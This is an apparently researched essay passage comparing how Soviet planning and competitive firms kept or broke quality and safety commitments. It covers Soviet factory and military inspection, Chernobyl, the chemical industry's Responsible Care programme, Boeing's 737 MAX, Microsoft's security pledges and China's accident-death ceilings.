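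After 1940 the government increasingly tried to reward good quality as well as punish poor quality. In 1967 it introduced the State Quality Mark, an emblem for products that an official commission judged to be of world standard. The mark brought factories prestige and financial advantages. But the commission certified a type of product, and the factory's own inspectors still had to check the individual items. A factory could therefore win the mark with a good model and still rush production at the end of the month.

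Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called the plan for 1976–80 the "five-year plan of efficiency and quality", but the output targets remained. When judging factories, planners later gave more weight to the share of products in the top quality category, which a factory could raise by persuading a commission. In the same period, officials promoted zero-defect schemes from the defence industry, but Harrison and Simonov found that these had little impact on civilian producers.

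By 1987 the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was telling workers that the quality problem had "reached the limit". Gorbachev's new government had an interest in disparaging earlier ones, but it went on to risk a fall in output to deal with the problem, which suggests that its concern was sincere.

### State acceptance from 1987

In January 1987 the government placed outside inspectors in about 1,500 industrial enterprises, under a system called state acceptance, or *gospriemka*. These were only 3% of industrial facilities, but they included many of the largest and produced a fifth of industrial output and 60% of civilian machinery. The inspectors did not report to the enterprise's director, and goods they rejected did not count towards the plan.

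The first effect was to disrupt production. In January and February, rejected goods awaiting repair averaged 10% to 20% of output, and industrial production fell below its level of a year earlier. By the middle of the year, total output was up 1.5%, but many products under inspection were still far behind.

| Product | Growth planned for 1987 | Actual growth, January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 2.0% | −5.5% |
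| Metal-cutting machine tools | 2.9% | −1.3% |
| Television sets | 4.1% | −10.0% |
| Washing machines | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Cars | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Harsh weather and transport problems also reduced output that winter, so inspection didn't cause the whole decline. But in April, industry as a whole grew modestly, while output of the goods that the new inspectors covered most heavily fell or stayed level with the year before.

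Workers lost their bonuses when inspectors rejected their work. Gorbachev acknowledged that pay had fallen by 20–30% at some plants. A team leader at one of them wrote in an open letter that 20 people had retired in the first two months and dozens had applied for jobs elsewhere. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages. A Communist Party journal estimated that managers caused 80% of quality problems, through poor organisation, and workers only 20%. If that was roughly right, the pay cuts fell largely on people who couldn't fix the problem.

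Some plants made real improvements. One went back to using technical documents that nobody had touched for ten years. Others built their own measuring equipment, and a machine-tool factory near Moscow began to base bonuses on whether goods passed inspection on the first, second or third attempt.

Rejections then fell quickly, dropping by 20% between the first and second quarters. Official figures in an earlier issue of JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988) put them at 0.5% of the goods submitted in September and 0.3% in October. The October rate was much higher for some products, including one ministry's washing machines (6.1%) and another's quartz watches (4.9%). But few refusals were final. Inspectors turned away 90 million roubles' worth of goods in September and October, yet definitively rejected only 45 million roubles' worth between January and October. Factories must have repaired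 many of the rest or persuaded the inspectors to pass them.

Evasion helps explain the low figures. One plant delayed its checks until after dark, when defects were harder to see. Another reused old approval stamps, and at least four called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then shipped what the workers made overnight. In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went straight to the shops. The CIA collected these cases from newspapers, which are more likely to report scandals, so the cases show how factories evaded inspection but not how often they did.

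Inspectors also granted formal exemptions. By June, an instrument plant near Moscow had obtained more than 40 temporary changes to its technical documents, which let it keep making substandard goods legally. Some exemptions were reasonable, because an enterprise can't make a good machine from bad parts, and many suppliers were outside the system. But an inspector who made allowances for every old machine and bad component would end up approving whatever the factory already made.

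The CIA couldn't tell whether Moscow had quietly decided to ease the controls or whether managers had forced it to. The most likely underlying reason is that the government still demanded the output it was asking inspectors to reject. Its modernisation programme needed new machinery on schedule, and Gorbachev said in June that nobody was released from the goals of the five-year plan. Some senior officials hinted that growth mattered less than quality, but they had not yet cut the targets. An inspector who rejected a tenth of a plant's output therefore created a shortfall that other officials had to explain.

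The government announced an expansion to 727 more enterprises from January 1988, but by that summer a Ukrainian economist wrote in *Pravda Ukrainy* that conversions to the system had slowed markedly. He thought independent inspection was necessary, but objected that it turned some of the best engineers into "watchmen". One plant's 24 inspectors had proposed just two improvements in a year. Some inspectors were also checking products designed in the 1960s, which were obsolete even when made perfectly.

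Radical economists criticised state acceptance for a different reason, arguing that only customers with a choice could enforce quality and that more inspectors meant more bureaucracy. The head of the state standards committee partly agreed, but said that inspection would still be needed wherever there was a monopoly.

### When the army sent its own inspectors

Gorbachev's system copied one that the Soviet military had used for decades. Under military acceptance, or *voenpriemka*, the defence ministry stationed its own inspectors in the factories that supplied it. The main rules date from 1930, and by 1940 the ministry had more than 20,000 inspectors and support staff. The inspectors could enter any part of a factory at any hour, examine its records, refuse its products and stop production.

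Military inspectors, unlike ordinary factory inspectors, worked for the buyer, the defence ministry. Soldiers would suffer if a gun misfired, which gave the ministry a reason to care about defects that the factory didn't have. The ministry also paid more to keep its inspectors independent. One factory inspector complained in 1947 that his staff averaged 400 roubles a month, while military officers doing similar work earned up to 2,000. Even in wartime, when the army badly needed officers at the front, the ministry rejected three proposals to merge its inspection services.

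Military inspectors found much that factory inspectors had missed or ignored. At one munitions plant in 1940, the factory's own inspectors scrapped 2.7% of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military inspector then scrapped a further 10.5%. In early 1934, a gun factory in Tula submitted its 3,000 carbines for approval 23,000 times, an average of nearly eight times each.

Records from tank factory no. 183 show how quality changed during the Second World War:

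| Tanks accepted by the military | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of defects | 7% | 14% | 29% | 49% |
| Average defects per tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Sent back for retesting | 36% | 14% | 5% | 5% |

This improvement was not due only to the inspectors, because the factory had been assembled from evacuated plants and its workers gained experience. The table also shows that inspectors across the industry eventually accepted 99% of the tanks supplied in July 1943. Technical faults accounted for 12% of Soviet tank losses during the war. Still, Soviet tanks helped to win the war, and an army facing invasion may reasonably prefer a faulty tank to none.

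Markevich and Harrison use a simple model to explain why rejections never fell to zero. Each period, the army expects quality to exceed the last period's level by an amount γ. It rejects a share of goods equal to β times the gap between the quality it expected and the quality it received. Once quality settles at a steady level, that gap is always γ, so the army keeps rejecting a share βγ. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, it rejects 10% of goods every period. Factories raise quality when rejections rise, so a stricter army gets better weapons, but it also gets fewer of them. The need to equip its soldiers therefore limits how strict it can be.

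### Capture or compromise

Factories tried to win the inspectors over. In 1933 the security police reported that some factories had set up bonus funds for military inspectors, usually basing the payments on how much output the inspectors accepted. The government banned such rewards in 1934. Factories then offered favours instead, and in 1938 the defence minister banned inspectors from taking apartments, furniture or cars.

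Harrison and Simonov describe this as regulatory capture. But when Markevich and Harrison later looked for corrupt inspectors in a wider range of archives, they found only one definite case of attempted bribery. In 1936 an inspector reported that a factory director had offered him money to accept substandard munitions for Spain. Many relevant files remain closed, so corruption may have been more common. But even without bribes, inspectors had reason to give way, because they were also responsible for supplying the army with weapons.

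Military inspectors were much more lenient about lateness than about defects. In April 1944, for example, an inspector and a factory director both signed a telegram claiming 101.5% of the month's plan, although they knew that the figure included some of May's output. Senior officials on both sides had approved the false report. Military inspectors had reported only two of the cases of *pripiski* (false reporting of output) that the party's auditors uncovered.

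Harrison and Markevich (2007), in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, argue that such lies were part of a bargain. Suppose the army has a budget for 1,000 sound tanks. A poor tank costs 80% as much to make but is worth only 60% as much in battle. Stalin can count tanks but can't easily judge them, so the factory can deliver 1,000 tanks and secretly make many of them poor. It can't make them all poor, because the army could cancel the order and spend the money on 1,250 poor tanks from another supplier, which would be worth as much as 750 sound ones. The factory therefore delivers the worst mixture that the army will tolerate:

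| | Sound tanks | Poor tanks | Value to the army, in sound tanks | Cost to the factory, in sound tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the contract requires | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What the factory delivers | 375 | 625 | 750 | 875 |
| Secret bargain | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

Both sides prefer the secret bargain to the mixture, since the army gets more fighting power and the factory spends less. Any number of sound tanks between 750 and 875 would leave both better off. But 800 tanks is visibly short of 1,000, and Stalin might punish everyone involved, so the inspector has to help the factory hide the shortage.

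The model explains why inspectors could be strict about quality and yet sign false reports. The archives don't prove that such bargains were behind every false report, and some officials may just have wanted to avoid trouble. Inspectors also upheld quality much less for some products than for others. In 1937, when one inspector might have to cover six or more footwear plants, up to half the boots that inspectors had accepted at some factories were substandard.

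Military acceptance worked better than civilian inspection, but it was expensive and relied on defence factories having first claim on good materials and skilled workers. No government can give every factory first claim. Harrison and Simonov think this is why Gorbachev's civilian version failed. His inspectors also represented the state in general, whereas military inspectors worked for the customer who would use the goods.

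### Chernobyl

A nuclear power station can't sell poor electricity as good electricity, so managers who want more output than they can safely produce have to cut back on precautions that customers never see. The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is therefore a harder test of how planning affected safety, and planning was only part of the cause.

The plant's RBMK reactors had two dangerous features. First, the water that cooled the core also absorbed neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer of them, so the reaction could speed up and boil still more water. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to stop the reaction, each had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the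 core and could speed up the reaction there for a few seconds.

Soviet engineers had evidence of both faults. In 1975 an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad damaged some of its fuel and showed how unstable the core could be. In 1983 tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods. The designers told other plants about it and said they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never imposed the limit.

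In 1979, the KGB warned the party leadership about poor construction at Chernobyl's second reactor, including misaligned columns and damaged waterproofing. The warning fits the usual account of hurried construction, but those defects didn't cause the explosion, which happened at the fourth reactor.

On the night of the accident, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep it running. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor blew apart.

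Four months later, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking the rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this account in its first report. Its revised report in 1992, INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design and withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at such low power, and switching off the emergency cooling system had not affected the outcome.

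INSAG still criticised the operators for departing from the test programme and leaving too few rods in the core. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, and the core had about eight, according to later calculations. But the operators could not easily see this figure, and nobody had properly explained that it determined whether the rods could shut the reactor down safely.

The Soviet Union had no separate nuclear regulator until 1983. INSAG judged that the regulatory system was too weak to resist pressure for production. A Soviet commission, whose findings INSAG published alongside its own, concluded that the reactor's design had violated the country's nuclear safety rules. So the country had formal safety rules, but no regulator had the independence and authority to shut the reactors down until they complied.

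This weakness is the clearest way planning contributed to the disaster. The historian Zhores Medvedev described another, which resembles the ordinary rush at the end of a plan period. By his account, the plant's director certified the fourth reactor as complete at the end of 1983, before it had passed the turbine test, because delay would have cost thousands of people their bonuses. The accident happened in 1986 during another attempt to complete that test. A successful test in 1983 would have made this attempt unnecessary, but the faults that made the accident possible would have remained.

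Secrecy did damage independently of output targets. Operators at Chernobyl didn't know the full story of the Leningrad accident, and the organisations that designed RBMKs had grown out of the nuclear weapons programme, where withholding information was normal. Officials in a planned economy could have shared the findings from Leningrad without giving up their output targets. Operators who understood the control rods would have had a strong reason to shut the reactor down on the night of the Chernobyl accident, and doing so would have lost only a little electricity.

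Planning did not dictate the reactor's physics either. Soviet planners also built pressurised-water reactors, which did not have this combination of faults. In Canada's CANDU reactors, built in a market economy, the chain reaction also speeds up when the coolant boils, but the effect is smaller and the designers added two independent fast shutdown systems. Soviet designers could have made the RBMK much safer. After the accident, engineers redesigned the control rods, added neutron absorbers to the core and used more highly enriched fuel. These changes cost money and took reactors out of service, which probably helps explain why ministries with electricity targets had not insisted on them earlier.

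## Repeated safety promises in chemicals, aircraft and software

Firms in the American chemical, aircraft and software industries have had to renew a safety promise after the first one failed. This happened even though they have competitors, shareholders and customers who can sue, unlike Soviet factories, which had captive customers and no rivals.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. A careful company therefore had a reason to want its careless rivals to improve.

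In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members signed up to ten principles and six codes listing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed actions but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

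Monitoring was weak. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Antitrust law is also an obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down together.

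Such a programme could still work if members shamed the laggards, came to share new values or taught one another better methods. It could also make things worse, because a dirty company could join to escape criticism and then do less. In research published in 2000, King and Lenox tested these predictions with the emissions that US plants must report by law. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

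Companies that joined the programme were dirtier to begin with, and their emissions relative to similar plants then improved more slowly than those of non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did. They therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did no good.

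The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. After 1990, reductions sped up only among companies outside the Responsible Care programme, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' and regulators' attention towards non-members. A spokesman could still have truthfully credited the industry with great progress during the Responsible Care years.

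Self-selection could also explain the slow improvement. If companies joined because they found pollution especially hard to reduce, they would have lagged with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join. Companies join as a whole, so Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then differs from that of a similar non-member, the programme is the likely cause.

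By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out between three and four years of progress at the average plant. The method fails if the New Jersey pressure also leads Dow to install cleaner equipment in Louisiana. But that error would make the programme's effect on pollution look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase.

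The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger put the effect on pollution per employee between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. The published estimate is a 15.1% rise. Both estimates are probably unreliable, but even a 2% fall, the most favourable result in the draft's range, would be a very small improvement for a programme with more than 100 required practices.

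The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched each member's plant with a similar non-member's, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

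A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice from other members can help a company do what already serves its interests, but gives it little reason to pay to prevent harm to others.

### Adding outside inspectors

The industry responded to criticism by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme.

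Certification addressed the most obvious weakness of Responsible Care, yet two later studies found no clear benefit from it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with non-members' before and after certification began. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents.

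| Study | Years | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members' emissions improved no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership cut accidents by 2.99 or 0.66 per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Certification had no detectable effect on emissions |
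| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Certification had no detectable effect on accidents |

There may have been an effect that wasn't detected, especially on accidents, which are rare enough that a modest improvement could be hard to see. Membership may also have prevented the easiest accidents already. But the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system. A company can have one without setting itself a demanding target, and even an honest inspector can't enforce a target that the promise doesn't require.

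Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft split the years into shorter periods and found no significant reduction in pollution in any of them, so Responsible Care doesn't appear to have reduced pollution at first and then stopped working. The programme may have reduced accidents from early on, even without an inspector.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified it in March 2017. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, selected employees, paid by the company, check for the FAA whether a design meets the rules. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators found several cases in which these employees had failed to pass on information that could have made the MAX safer. In 2016, one of them raised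 concerns inside Boeing but didn't relay them to the FAA.

In 2015 Boeing settled a series of FAA cases by paying $12 million and agreeing to improve its compliance with safety rules over the next five years. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had missed some of the agreement's goals.

By then two MAX aircraft had crashed. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how that sensor failed on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia on 28 October 2018, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use the switches that cut power to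 the part of the tail MCAS controlled, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the use of the switches. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157.

People have disagreed about how much of this was Boeing's fault. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs its mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, put far more blame on Boeing's design and on an FAA they considered captured by the company. These explanations are partly compatible, because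 pilots can't be familiar with a system that nobody has properly explained to them. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, so general inexperience is a poor explanation.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, Boeing had kept its formal commitments and still sold a dangerous aircraft. The House staff concluded that the rules needed to be fixed.

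### The 2021 agreement and the missing bolts

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises under the agreement. Boeing admitted responsibility, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and promised to run an effective anti-fraud programme. The agreement required Boeing to report on its own progress but did not impose an independent monitor.

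On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported its findings in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing's factory workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets, without filling in the required record. They closed it the next day, when none of the specialists meant to do the job were working. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the work.

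Boeing had a voluntary safety management system at the time, meant to find such risks before they caused an accident. The NTSB judged that the system had been inadequate for the previous two years and had lacked formal FAA oversight. The FAA also knew that Boeing had recurring problems with records of removed parts, and the NTSB faults it in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* for failing to make sure that Boeing fixed them. One of the NTSB's 19 new recommendations is that the FAA keep inspection records for longer than five years, so that inspectors can see whether a problem has come back.

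The door plug failure and the MCAS crashes had different technical causes, one in manufacturing and the other in design, but both show how a check can fail when inspectors depend on the people they are checking for information. FAA officials didn't hear some of the concerns about the MAX, and Boeing's quality inspectors didn't know that anyone had opened the plug. These cases don't prove that Boeing's whole safety effort had collapsed, because a large manufacturer will have some unrelated failures.

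In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to properly design, implement and enforce the anti-fraud programme it had promised, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The finding did not concern the bolts, but the accident brought much more scrutiny, and nobody can know whether prosecutors would have reached the same conclusion without it.

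### A penalty that nobody imposed

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the government presented a new deal that had no monitor and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Prosecutors would drop the charge, and Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, as Fortune (2025) reports.

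Prosecutors argued that the deal guaranteed benefits that a trial might not, and that Boeing had made "meaningful progress" on its anti-fraud programme. Some of the victims' families supported it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), Judge O'Connor called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession. He noted that the government had wanted an independent monitor because Boeing had failed to reform itself, but now proposed to rely on a consultant chosen by Boeing. He concluded that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, because the law let him refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or ignored the victims' rights.

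The appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May. In September, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a $444.5 million fund would soon start paying the estates of the 346 people killed, an average of about $1.3 million each. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

Boeing was penalized for its conduct, but breaking its promise had a surprisingly small legal consequence. Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing could be prosecuted if it broke the terms. The government declared a breach, then ended the case without a trial or conviction. A company that watched this could reasonably expect to negotiate after a breach of its own. That expectation works much like a soft budget constraint, except that Boeing's obligation was to the law rather than to a lender.

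Boeing's promises did not clearly work in any period on record. The company did not meet some terms of the 2015 settlement, and prosecutors judged its anti-fraud programme inadequate after three years. The MAX had no further fatal crashes between 2019 and 2024, but this is only weak evidence of improvement, because airlines and regulators had grounded the planes for much of that time and Boeing had redesigned MCAS before the planes returned to service.

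### Microsoft's first security pledge

Security flaws in software are safety problems when intruders can use them to cause harm. In 2001 two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, infected many computers running Microsoft's server software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to every employee that they should put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose between them.

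In response to the memo, Microsoft stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while some 8,500 employees took security training and searched existing code for flaws. From 2004 it required most product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle. A team had to work out how an attacker might abuse its design, scan its code with automated tools, and pass a final review by security specialists from outside the team. A team that failed could miss its release date, a penalty that Responsible Care members did not face.

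The early results were good. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, two of the managers who built the process, reported in 2005 that Microsoft had issued 24 bulletins on serious flaws in Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period after its release. Microsoft later counted 66 publicly known flaws in the first year of Windows Vista, compared with 119 for Windows XP.

The pledge probably improved Windows, although Microsoft chose these measures itself and a bulletin can cover one flaw or several. Newer versions of Windows also left more features switched off by default, which reduces the number of serious flaws without improving the code but is still a legitimate way to protect customers. Outside researchers were searching harder for flaws by the time of Vista, so equally bad software should have produced a higher count.

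### The 2023 intrusion and the second pledge

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so they could forge those tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it open business and government accounts too.

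The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private security experts, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the procedure caused a large cloud outage. It had no automatic system to replace them or to warn staff that a key was too old. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using activity logs that came only with a more expensive subscription.

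The board concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from the priority in Gates's memo, and the company's handling of its keys fits that conclusion. Every customer can see an outage immediately, but an old key does no visible harm until someone steals it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this imbalance between measured and unmeasured work.

Another explanation is that Microsoft never properly extended the first promise to its new business. The 2004 process was designed for software that a team finishes, reviews and ships. A cloud service is never finished, and its security depends heavily on daily operations such as replacing keys. Microsoft could have followed the old process and still left the new risk uncovered. Its opponents had also become stronger, since government hackers are more patient than the people who wrote Code Red. These points don't excuse a seven-year-old key, but they suggest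 that a safety promise can weaken without anyone abandoning it, because the company's work changes.

Microsoft announced its second pledge, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. That same month, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check, and used it to reach senior executives' email. In May 2024, a month after the board published its findings, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features. Gates had given almost exactly the same instruction 22 years earlier. Nadella also tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security, which Gates's memo had not done.

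Microsoft has since published several progress reports. In April 2025 it reported devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work over 11 months. It said five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had advanced significantly. It had given 92% of its employees' everyday accounts a form of login that resists stolen passwords, and by November 2025 it put the figure for users and devices above 99%. The Russian hackers would have found an account protected this way much harder to enter. But the figures mostly measure work done, not how often intruders still succeed. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first repair proved incomplete.

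Of the three industries, software provides the best evidence of a promise that worked for years and then weakened. Microsoft began both of its efforts because it had been embarrassed in front of customers and governments. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the review board, which reduced one source of that pressure. Outsiders must now rely more on Microsoft's own account of whether the second pledge is working.

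### Why disasters distort the record

Investigators write long reports about crashes and intrusions but not about companies that had none, so a collection of famous cases will make broken promises look more common than they are. Suppose 100 companies make a safety promise. Ninety keep it and each have a 1% chance of disaster, while ten neglect it and each have a 20% chance. On average, 0.9 of the careful companies and two of the negligent ones will suffer a disaster. Someone who studies only the disasters will find that 69% of the companies had neglected their promise, although only 10% of all 100 did.

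Hindsight also makes neglect easier to find, as it did after the shuttle accidents. Evidence of sloppiness at a company that had a disaster, such as Boeing's missing record, is much more informative when someone has also looked for it at a company that had no disaster.

The timing of promises creates the opposite error. Companies usually make them after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be closer to average. If a company averages four serious incidents a year and makes its promise after a year with eight, it should expect the number to halve even if the promise changes nothing. This could explain some of Microsoft's improvement after 2001, although luck can't easily explain lower flaw counts in two successive generations of Windows.

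These problems affect the Boeing case and NASA's two shuttle losses most. They can show how a promise failed, but not how often such promises fail. The studies of Responsible Care are much less affected, because they cover thousands of plants, including those where nothing notable happened, and compare members with non-members. But researchers chose to study Responsible Care because it was famous, and King and Lenox caution that it is a single case of self-regulation, however many plants it includes. Researchers could estimate how often promises fail more fairly by starting from a list of promises and following every one, as Wang and colleagues did with the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on AI.

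## How planned and competitive systems fail differently

Soviet factory directors and American chief executives have both broken safety commitments, but under different pressures. The table describes the typical case in each system, though both had exceptions.

| Question | Soviet planning | Competitive firms |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Output against the plan | Sales, profit and share price |
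| Who pays for harm? | Mostly users and the public | The firm, up to the value of its assets, if someone can trace the harm to it |
| Can users leave? | Rarely | Usually |
| Who inspects? | The factory's own staff, or the customer's officers in the defence industry | The firm's own staff, with outside auditors or a regulator in some industries |
| Can failure end the organisation? | Hardly ever | Yes, though governments rescue some firms |
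| What sets the pace? | Plan deadlines | Rivals and investors |

Planned and competitive systems share two failures. Both reward managers for something easier to count than safety, and in both, inspection breaks down when inspectors depend on the people they check. Soviet factory inspectors were in this position, as were Boeing employees who inspected for the FAA decades later.

The two systems differ most clearly when users notice a product's faults. Markevich and Harrison use the economists' term "experience goods" for products whose quality buyers learn mainly by using them. Soviet buyers couldn't switch brands after a bad experience, as buyers in a competitive market can, so what they learned was much less useful.

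Suppose a product has two faults, each costing $40,000 a year to fix. The first drives away 50 customers a year, each worth $1,000 in profit. The second has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to bystanders. A competitive firm with $5 million in assets will fix the first fault because doing so saves $50,000 a year. It won't fix the second, because it can't lose more than its assets, which makes its expected loss only $5,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for society. A Soviet factory whose customers can't buy elsewhere has little reason to fix either fault.

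The threat of bankruptcy punishes careless firms but can also tempt a struggling one to cut precautions. A soft budget constraint removes both effects.

Planners can slow a whole industry at once, which gives them an advantage over a competitive firm that can slow only itself and may lose business by doing so. But planners have to want to slow down, and Moscow kept its production targets even during the inspection drive of 1987.

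Some differences in the table have causes other than planning. The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship with a censored press, and a state-run industry in a freer country might hide fewer faults. NASA, for example, had no domestic rival, but outsiders investigated both shuttle accidents and published their findings.

### China's limits on accidental deaths

China combined state safety targets with a market for coal. In 2004 its government gave each province ceilings on accidental deaths, including deaths in coal mines. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. Mines sold much of their coal at market prices, which rewarded output. Soviet planners, by contrast, had set targets for output and struggled to protect safety.

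Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported accident deaths with its ceiling. In every category of accident, they found far fewer reports just above the ceiling than just below it.

Safer mines alone wouldn't produce a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and averages 100 a year. If the deaths are independent, it will have exactly 100 in about 4.0% of years and exactly 101 in about 3.9%. If better safety lowers the average to 90, these figures fall to 2.3% and 2.1%. Both totals become rarer, but their frequencies stay close. A large gap between them suggests that officials left out some deaths or moved them to another category.

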